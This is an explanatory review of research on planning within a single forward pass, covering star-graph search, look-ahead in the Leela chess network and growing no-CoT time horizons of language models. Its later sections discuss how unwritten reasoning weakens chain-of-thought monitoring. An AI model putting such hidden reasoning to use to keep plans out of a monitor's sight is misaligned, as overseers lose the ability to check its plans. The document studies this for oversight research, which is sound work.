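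In another experiment, a network trained on balanced graphs that needed a look-ahead of at most 12 could also solve puzzles with look-aheads of 13 and 14, but no further. It had therefore not learned perfect doubling, in which the reach grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a network that can look 12 steps ahead can also look 16. Saparov and colleagues found that many of its merges combined smaller sets than the largest available. They point out that training did not push it to do better, because it had more layers than it needed for 12 steps.

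Larger graphs caused a different failure. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned their training puzzles fell almost to zero. They then kept the graphs at 31 vertices and made the networks larger. The larger networks reached mediocre performance sooner but were not consistently better at getting from there to a full solution. An architecture closer to that of modern language models showed the same pattern.

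Letting networks write out their steps helped only partly. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue a written depth-first search one vertex at a time, and three layers were enough to learn this. But the task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more total computation to learn it, though fewer examples. The researchers conclude that making transformers bigger is unlikely to produce reliable search with standard training, though they allow that much larger models or a gradual progression from easy to hard puzzles might.

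### An early failure and its explanation

The first experiments on star graphs suggested that language models could not learn to find paths on them. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks to write out the whole path from start to goal, using 200,000 example graphs of a fixed shape. The networks included small ones trained from scratch and a larger one, GPT-2, that had already been trained on ordinary text. They learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they picked the right branch no more often than random guessing.

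Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed teacher forcing, the training method in which a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Given the correct first vertex, the model can find the second by looking up a single edge, and so on to the end of the path. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. To confirm that the networks had learned this cheat, they replaced the correct first vertex with a random neighbour of the start. The networks almost always followed that branch to its end, even though it usually led away from the goal.

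Because of the cheat, the network can learn about planning only from the first vertex, and this is hard. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine the solution as a chain of operations, and training has to select each one from a set of candidates. One wrong operation makes the final answer wrong, so a partly correct chain scores no better than a random one. If there are 10 candidates for each of 5 operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations improves the answer.

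Two changes to training supported this account. Networks trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, learned the task easily because each step required only one look-up. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier vertices during training, which made the cheat impossible, some networks solved some of the easier graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that next-token prediction itself was at fault and, according to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), offered the star graph as evidence that it cannot teach every task. Later work doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Frydenlund confirmed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) that an eight-layer language model could not learn the original task, even on a graph of nine vertices and with 100 million training samples. But he found several small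 changes that made it learnable, including hiding or replacing some of the earlier vertices and listing the edges of each branch in order. He argues that these changes work because they break the problem into smaller parts that the network can learn separately, and that preventing the cheat isn't essential. None of his methods worked well on larger graphs.

The training objective also matters. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict several tokens at once learned to solve star graphs by reasoning backwards from the goal. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested models that fill in hidden tokens in any order. In eight training runs that differed only in their random starting point, only some of the models solved the puzzle. An ordinary next-token model in the same study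 did no better than guessing.

### How many steps can a network discover by itself?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how deep a plan a network can discover without help. The network had to give only the first vertex on the path, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. They trained each network on star graphs of a single depth (the number of links from start to goal), so it had no easier puzzles to start from. Its only feedback was the correct answer, with no information about the steps in between.

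For each depth, the researchers tried stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They rescaled accuracy into a skill score, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted a network as able to plan at a given depth if, for at least one number of branches, guessing would produce a score that high less than once in 100,000 tests. They tested a small eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, and several large language models, most of which were fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task).

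| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The limit was usually abrupt. The small transformer solved three-step puzzles perfectly with up to five branches but showed no skill on four-step puzzles. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on five-step puzzles with every number of branches except four, but did no better than guessing at six steps. Model size helped much more with the number of branches than with depth. Qwen 2.5-7B solved three-step puzzles with ten branches, which the small transformer could not, but it also failed at four steps.

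The GPT-5.4 result is not directly comparable with the others because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for that model. Xu and colleagues instead gave it three solved examples and turned off its written reasoning. It reached a depth of seven steps with the examples and five without them. Because the model was not fine-tuned, seven is a lower bound on what training might achieve. The model was still detectably better than chance at that depth, but its average skill had already fallen to 0.63 at six steps.

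Versions of the small transformer with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps, so a shortage of layers doesn't explain why it stopped at three. Adding attention heads or widening the network didn't help either, and sometimes made three-step puzzles harder to learn.

The course of training suggests that Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the first vertex is a better explanation. The networks first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which gave them the accuracy of a random guess. Then they either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance while memorising the training examples. The account would predict this pattern because no partial solution improves the answer.

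The networks that succeeded seem to have traced back from the goal. With three or more branches, the small transformer's attention concentrated on the edges of the correct branch. With four or five, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers to edges closer and closer to the start. Xu and colleagues saw no such pattern in the networks that failed. They measured attention but didn't alter it, so their evidence for this method is weaker than Saparov and colleagues' evidence for merging.

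### Executing a method and discovering it

Language models could apply a method to longer puzzles than they could learn it from. Models trained only on five-step puzzles solved puzzles of up to eight steps at better than chance, and in one of the paper's more detailed results, GPT-4o reached nine. Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step puzzles never did better than guessing.

Models can also be limited in executing a strategy they have learned. On puzzles deeper than those they had trained on, many of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers were vertices further along the correct branch, apparently because the models started tracing back from the goal but stopped too soon. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

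Xu and colleagues also taught the method directly, by training models to write out each vertex as they traced back from the goal. The language models learned this easily, within about 20 training updates, even on puzzles with 20 steps. The small transformer solved 20-step puzzles with up to five branches but failed on those with ten.

Xu and colleagues then gradually removed the small transformer's written steps, so it had to do more and more of the work internally. With two branches, it eventually solved six-step puzzles in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had discovered by itself. With three or more branches, it still failed at four steps. So at least in the simplest case, an eight-layer network could carry out a plan that ordinary training didn't find.

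This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. Saparov and colleagues trained on a mixture of look-aheads, and their small networks solved puzzles that needed 15 steps or more. Each extra step repeats the same operation, so a network that has learned to look two steps ahead needs only a small change to look three. In the example with 10 candidates for each of 5 operations, a network that can learn one operation at a time has to try at most 50 candidates, compared with 100,000 if it has to find all five at once. With eight operations, it's 80 candidates versus 100 million. These numbers are only an illustration, since gradient descent doesn't try candidates one by one, but with growth this fast, a much larger model might gain only a step or two if it has to find all the operations at once.

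The failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported is consistent with this pattern. They trained each network on graphs of a single size and did not examine the shallow puzzles on which Xu and colleagues later found some success.

The studies differ in network design as well as in puzzle difficulty. Most of Saparov's networks could pass information between any two positions in the list of edges, whereas each position in an ordinary language model can use only what came before it. Frydenlund found that this restriction accounts for part of the difficulty of star graphs, because the network needs a different rule depending on which of two connected edges comes first in the list. He also points out that Saparov and colleagues did not try star graphs with models that have this restriction.

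The ceilings for the large models may also depend on the amount of training. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 examples at each setting, the number that OpenAI recommends, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models were trained on 2,000. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceilings, but they doubt it would raise them much, because more data did not get the open models past their limits. Frydenlund's experiments support this view, since training on 100 million samples failed on puzzles with four steps.

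Xu and colleagues think their results are encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning to check for harmful plans. If models cannot discover deep plans inside a forward pass, they have to write them down where a monitor can see them. This argument is strongest for plans that a model would have to discover all at once. When training included easier versions of the same problem, small networks learned to look much further ahead without writing anything, so the argument is weaker in those cases.

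Ordinary training data is more likely than a set of star graphs with one fixed depth to include easier versions of a problem. In chess, for example, some good moves win a piece immediately and others gain an advantage only several moves later, so a network could learn short look-ahead first and then extend it.

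## Chess networks that choose a move in one pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It normally combines a neural network with an external tree search, which explores possible moves and the opponent's replies. The network suggests which moves to try and estimates who is winning. With the search running, Leela is often a close runner-up to Stockfish in computer chess competitions, according to *Chessformer* (2026). Researchers can also turn the search off and play whichever move the network rates highest. Each decision then takes a single forward pass, so the network's fixed number of layers caps the serial computation available for each move.

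The network still plays well under this cap. Jenner and colleagues report that a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and scores each move from the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

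The network's developers trained it on records of tree searches by an earlier Leela network, so its 15 layers have to approximate the result of a long search. The network might do this by looking ahead, or it might only have learned which moves tend to work in which kinds of position.

### Finding positions that need look-ahead

Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues searched for ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the network has to choose the first move, the opponent makes the second, and the network's side makes the third.

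The researchers used a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy puzzles. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave any of the winning player's moves more than a 10% probability. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network to represent a solution it misses. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that the third move was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

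The researchers also needed an altered version of each position for activation patching. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that sharply lowered Leela's rating of the winning move but hardly affected the weak network's. Patching should then identify what Leela computes and the weak network doesn't.

### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

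In one puzzle, White's only winning move is a knight check on g6. Black has to capture the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the file in front of Black's king and lets White's rook move from d4 to h4 for checkmate. Without the rook move, White would only lose a knight.

The altered version of this puzzle differs from the original only at the square h6. When Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, h6 mattered most in the early layers, as expected. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers, it was g6, because the network reads the knight move's score from there.

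The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the network picks the right move divided by the probability that it doesn't. At layer 10 (the layers are numbered 0 to 14), patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among all squares other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

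The information at h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often moves it there. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. When the researchers set the weight linking the third move's target to the first move's target to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

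Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that lands there. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect, so the network seems to use the matching heads to compute what the piece could do from its future square.

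As a third line of evidence, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the target square of the third move, given that of the first. The probe was 92% accurate after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was only 15% accurate, so the first probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

### What the selected puzzles show

Because of how the positions were selected, these results are good evidence that look-ahead can occur in a single pass, but not of how often it does. In the discussion after the paper's announcement, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in ordinary ones.

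The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing the piece that just moved, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where removing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than removing the other 4,095, so that head's role may be largely specific to sacrifices.

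Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network searches. Each of their puzzles has one clearly best line, and they didn't test whether the network compares it with others. A network could follow a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe move without examining alternatives.

### Look-ahead or a complicated pattern?

One commenter doubted that the results showed look-ahead at all, suggesting that the network could have learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its performance just as much.

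The commenter thought the difference would show up in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had included the bishop's defence, a pattern-matcher would miss that the bishop blocks the checkmate, but a network that followed the moves could notice it. Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A rule might apply only to a rook on h4, to rooks anywhere on that file, to every rook checkmate, or to bishops as well. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed out that the same attention heads help in many different positions.

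The puzzle experiments show that the network's choice of move depends on information about a later move, which is enough for look-ahead in the sense used here. A simple association between the shape of a position and a good first move would not explain why the rook heads matter when the later move is made by a rook and the knight heads matter when it is made by a knight. The experiments don't establish how general the mechanism is, because they don't control the network's training data.

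### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network and 2,200 additional seven-move puzzles. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn, counting the one being chosen. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but still better than on a network with random weights, and Cruz suggests that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

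The network seems to reuse the same components to look different numbers of moves ahead. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responds to the pattern of target squares and is most active when a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves somewhere else, whether this happens on moves one to three or three to five. Another head in the same layer does similar work in some longer puzzles, mostly those that don't end in checkmate.

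However, the importance of the fifth move varies a lot between types of puzzle. Even among three-move puzzles, no single attention head had a strong effect when all three moves had different target squares. In these cases, the network may spread look-ahead over many heads or rely on it less.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. If the two lines are A and B, disrupting the target square of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. The later part of each line therefore seems to affect how likely the network is to choose that line's first move over the other's.

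This is closer to search than anything in the original paper, since the network represents two options and compares them using information about what follows. But the puzzles were chosen because the network was undecided, so they don't show how often it makes this kind of comparison. They also don't show it generating new candidates after rejecting the first ones. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

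Research on BT4, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers but is wider, suggests that it too handles candidate moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simplified stand-ins for the parts of each layer. These stand-ins break the parts' activity into more interpretable units called features. For each of the network's top two moves, the researchers listed the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their combined features. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

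Lin and colleagues also examined the knight sacrifice on g6. As the network settled on the knight move, features for a rook attack became active at h4, and a feature in the last layer carried this information back to g6. They therefore found the same kind of look-ahead with a different method and in a different Leela network, although only in one example. The 7% figure is broader evidence that the network evaluates moves in parallel, but it doesn't show how far ahead the network follows each one.

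### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it doesn't always play the move that results. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how the preferred move changes from layer to layer in the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. At each layer, they cancelled the contributions of all later layers and let the network's output stage choose a move from what was left. They then had these cut-down versions play a tournament:

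| Last layer contributing | Playing strength (Elo rating) |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The last three layers add more than half of the full network's rating. The middle layers add little to it, but patching showed that future moves matter most around layers 10 and 11, just before the rating rises. Those layers may work out consequences that the output stage can't use until later layers move them to the right squares.

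In some puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required that the full network find the rest of the solution after the correct first move. Most of these puzzles involve sacrifices, and in 68% of them the network finally chose a quiet move, one that gives no check and captures nothing.

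The network often drops the right move very late. In each layer, attention is followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after the last round of attention, and the error came in the last feed-forward part. That part can't bring in new information from other squares, so the network is probably giving different weight to information it already has, rather than rejecting the sacrifice after finding a better defence.

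### Was look-ahead working?

An intermediate layer could choose a sacrifice by chance, or because it favours aggressive moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles, and found the same patterns as in solved ones. The probe for the third move reached 79%, against 90% on solved puzzles. In 86% of the puzzles where they could run the comparison, patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares.

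They also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the single link in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and also cutting the matching link in a layer-13 head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the strongest other link in each of the two heads did so in only 7.5%. Look-ahead was therefore necessary in a large minority of cases. The true share may be higher, because the information can travel by other routes, but the results don't show that every forgotten solution came from look-ahead.

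Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. They used hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish to score moves for qualities such as king safety and threats. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers put increasing weight on defence. They then pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

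That supports their explanation, but puzzles are a favorable test of it because the winning move is often a sacrifice. Making a network bolder should therefore help even if it hasn't found the solution. In a general set, the same push solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Across that whole set, it gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Pushing in random directions helped less, which suggests that the preference for safety matters, but removing an override can't account for all of the 71.7%.

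Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had taught the network to reject the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles. They ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the solution, but they probably never came up in training. Cautious moves are usually sensible in ordinary games, and the network seems to favour them even in rare positions where its own look-ahead supports a sacrifice.

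The network's estimate of who is winning is also wrong in these positions. Its average win probability is 21.6% before the sacrifice and 75.6% after it. The low first figure is about what one would expect if the estimate reflects how the network itself would play. When Sandmann and colleagues averaged the estimates after every legal move, weighted by how likely the network was to choose each one, they got 23.0%. A player who had seen the winning line would be confident before starting it, but the network's low estimate shows only that it probably won't play the line, not whether it has worked the line out.

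Lin and colleagues describe a similar mistake in BT4. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed one of White's pawns, which plays no part in the checkmate, the queen move rose to 91.7%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. Checkmate in one requires hardly any look-ahead, so a shortage of layers can't explain this error.

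### What the cap rules out

The network learned to look ahead with only 15 layers, but that limit rules out checking every possible line of play. A chess player often has around 30 legal moves, which makes about 27,000 possible three-move lines and 22 billion seven-move lines. The network can't check these one after another in 15 layers. It also doesn't have room to follow them all side by side, because it passes only 49,152 numbers from one layer to the next (768 for each square), or fewer than two for each three-move line. It therefore has to use learned judgement to pick out a few lines.

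The look-ahead researchers have found fits these constraints. The network stores information about a future move at the square where the piece will land, and a few attention heads move that information directly to the square of the current move. The network can process alternative lines of play in parallel. This look-ahead differs from the merging method on graphs, where a network expands the reachable set of every vertex at once.

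The cap may not be the only reason for this form. Lin and colleagues link the parallel processing to the output stage, which scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on and so encourages the network to gather information about different moves in different places. Separating the two influences would require training otherwise identical networks with different numbers of layers and comparing how far ahead they look.

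Some evidence suggests that adding layers would not automatically let a network plan further ahead. A commenter on the announcement by Jenner and colleagues noted that a related chess transformer, trained to imitate an engine's evaluations, seemed to stop improving at around eight layers. He suspected that better look-ahead was hard to learn, as it was for the star graphs that even 32-layer networks failed to solve.

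Longer plans don't seem to rely more on later layers. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of any chosen rating. He switched off its attention heads one at a time to find which layers mattered most for a given move. When he raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the weights, the layers that mattered were on average 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer later for forks. But the shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one.

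Performance falls gradually as solutions get longer. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on thousands of checkmate puzzles. It solved 99.6% of checkmates in one, 89.0% of checkmates in three and 70.7% of checkmates in five, which take nine moves counting both players. A network that could see only seven moves ahead could still solve many of the checkmates in five, because it can often choose a promising first move without seeing the end, and it gets a fresh forward pass on every later turn. Such a limit on each decision is therefore less restrictive in a game than in a puzzle that demands the whole plan at once.

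## Language models answering without written reasoning

A chess network runs a new forward pass on every turn, and a language model runs one for every token it writes. A language model that can reason in writing therefore runs many passes before it answers. If a test bans the chain of thought, the model has a single pass to work out the answer and choose its first token. This limit is fixed, like Leela's 15 layers. Training that rewards shorter reasoning is different because the model can still write out its reasoning when a problem requires it.

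### What the ban limits

The cap on computation is strict only for the first token. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* points out that an answer of m tokens takes m passes in sequence, so a 32-token limit does not restrict the model to a single pass. This hardly matters when the answer is one multiple-choice letter, but it can matter a lot in a long sentence, because the early words may carry intermediate results even if nobody would call them reasoning.

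A model also stores the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and later passes can use them. This avoids repeating work, but it doesn't add depth the way a written token does. As He and colleagues explain, each layer can use only what the layer below it computed at earlier positions. Suppose a model with 100 layers settles on a rhyme at layer 60 while it processes the end of a line. At the next word, layer 61 can use the rhyme, which leaves 40 layers to build on it. Later words can use anything the model adds at layer 80 only from layer 81 onward, so a chain of hidden computation can't be longer than 100 layers, however many words it spans. Only a written token goes back to the first layer, and it carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

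Filler before the answer, such as a row of dots, has the same effect as a longer prompt, so He and colleagues conclude that it can replace a chain of thought only on tasks that a network can do in parallel.

The experiments with successive shuffles also measured how many shuffles a network can track in one pass. Networks with two layers could track about 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The eight-layer networks tracked almost 14 shuffles per layer, so they must have combined several at a time. During training, all these networks received the correct running result after every shuffle. Other networks were trained to write down only some of the running results, which required combining a few shuffles in each pass. They never did better than chance, so training can fail to find a method even when a network has more than enough layers to carry it out.

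### Measuring difficulty in minutes

Ordinary questions aren't labeled with the number of steps they need, so *Think Fast* (June 2026) measures difficulty by how long a person would take and by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, uses. The study tested 14 models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks.

It then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on easy questions to near-certain failure on hard ones. A common form of the curve gives the chance of success on a question that takes a person t minutes as

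1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b sets how steeply the curve falls and h is the model's time horizon, the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 3 minutes and b is 1, the model answers 67% of 90-second questions, 33% of 6-minute questions and 20% of 12-minute questions. A horizon of 3 minutes is therefore not a sharp limit.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Across the models, the horizon without written reasoning doubled every 373 days, compared with about 182 days when models could reason in writing. Over three years, a horizon would grow roughly eightfold at the slower rate and 65-fold at the faster one. But the interval for the 373-day estimate runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182, so the two horizons might be growing equally fast.

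### A jump in 2026

The next large model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, broke the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the team behind *Think Fast*, puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the team had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. At one doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken well over two years.

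The estimate is rough because Astra answers nearly all the test questions correctly. A logistic fit needs questions that the model often gets wrong, and the test has so few of these that small changes in the fit can greatly change the estimated horizon.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models that AISI tested had reached 6 minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives AISI's estimate as 30 minutes, but both figures are far above the earlier trend.

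AISI tracks unwritten reasoning because it weakens chain-of-thought monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, reports that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than AISI expected.

### Better pretraining, about the same number of layers

The improvement in newer models doesn't seem to come from having more layers. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, find that leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. They add that many of a transformer's layers typically contribute very little, so a model could improve by using its existing layers better.

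Astra's design complicates the comparison because it is reportedly a looped transformer, which gains serial depth by running the same layers more than once before producing a token (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's hidden serial depth is not much greater than GPT-4's. If so, extra depth can explain little of the jump.

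Pretraining seems to matter more. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out their steps. Some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, could strengthen a different ability, controlling what the written reasoning contains.

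OpenAI's published perplexity figures fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz infers that most of OpenAI's earlier progress came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. That would help explain why performance with written reasoning improved faster for a while. This pattern in the figures may partly reflect how OpenAI measured perplexity, since it used only a small amount of text that its models hadn't trained on.

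A correlation with perplexity does not show what the better models are doing within a forward pass. Pretraining on more text gives a model more facts and shortcuts, and may also teach it to chain more steps together. Each of these would raise the time horizon.

### Harder questions or more steps?

How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to its serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. Someone who adds a hundred numbers at two seconds each takes over three minutes, but a network that adds them in pairs needs only seven rounds. Scrambling a number a hundred times, each time starting from the previous result, might also take a person a few minutes, but a network needs all hundred steps if the scrambling has no shortcut.

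Counting o3-mini's reasoning tokens has a similar problem. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,500 tokens runs 150,000 layer computations in sequence. GPT-5.5 can't fit that many into one pass, so when it immediately answers a question on which o3-mini writes 1,500 reasoning tokens, it must reach the answer differently, perhaps by doing many of the steps in parallel, using a shorter method or recalling a memorized answer.

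Memory is a serious problem for these tests because a model that has seen the solution to a competition problem can recall it in one pass, even though the problem might take a student half an hour. Less direct forms of memory are harder to rule out. A model that has seen thousands of similar problems may recognise which formula applies and skip the steps a student uses to find it. This counts as real ability for most purposes, but it needn't involve any look-ahead. New questions with random details, such as the labels in a star graph, measure steps better because the model has nothing to recall.

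The prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.4, for instance, solved deeper star graphs when Xu and colleagues showed it worked examples first. A low score may therefore mean that a model used its single pass poorly because the task was unfamiliar.

Results are hard to compare between tasks. He and colleagues took open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, replaced their written reasoning with filler and made them answer immediately. The models solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the largest did best. Written reasoning added 52 to 60 percentage points, with no clear trend by model size. Larger models could solve more problems without written reasoning, but they also used it to solve problems that smaller models couldn't solve even with it.

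The largest of these models, Qwen3-32B, did much worse when it had to follow explicit steps. The researchers gave it the starting orientation of an object, a list of rotations and a table of what each rotation does. After four rotations, it picked the right orientation from 60 possibilities 62% of the time with written reasoning, but at most 3% of the time without it, which is close to guessing.

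He and colleagues present this as an example of a task too serial for one pass. That explanation is doubtful for only four rotations, since their own four-layer networks tracked about 30 shuffles. The Qwen models also failed without written reasoning on an easier version, equivalent to moving a hand around a dial with 60 positions, which a network can solve by counting. The models probably had enough layers but had never learned to do this kind of task in a single pass.

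Scores on tasks that require serial reasoning are better evidence that Astra can take more steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher scores on these tasks, including one in which each look-up supplies the item for the next. If the contents of such a chain are new, the model can't answer from facts it learned in pretraining. Scores also rose on visual puzzles and questions about cause and effect, where better pattern recognition could help as well. The increase in the time horizon therefore probably comes partly from Astra taking more steps, but the 40-minute figure doesn't measure how many it can take.

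Following a chain of look-ups also doesn't require choosing between possible actions. To show that a model plans, researchers have to show that it represents something it may write later and that this representation changes what it writes now.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen turn that requirement into a definition of latent planning with two conditions. The model must internally represent a later word or idea, and that representation must cause the model to produce it, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier text that prepares for the word or idea, which they call backward planning.

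They give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example that fails the definition. A model may already represent Austin when it reaches the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't influence the word leading up to "Austin".

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally ends with "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" over "a" only if it has some information about the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on similar sentences. All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, also wrote "a" every time "an" was correct. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases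 that called for it.

The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they could work out the noun or number. In another task, they had to continue a sentence about five dogs of which four had left. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they didn't use that number in time to choose the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

To look inside the models, the researchers used simplified stand-ins for parts of each layer, much as Lin and colleagues did with chess. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article. When they switched these features off, the models became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features' activity by five in cases where the models had failed, "an" became much more likely, while boosting random features did not help.

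Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". The models apparently write "a" by default and need the plan only to override it.

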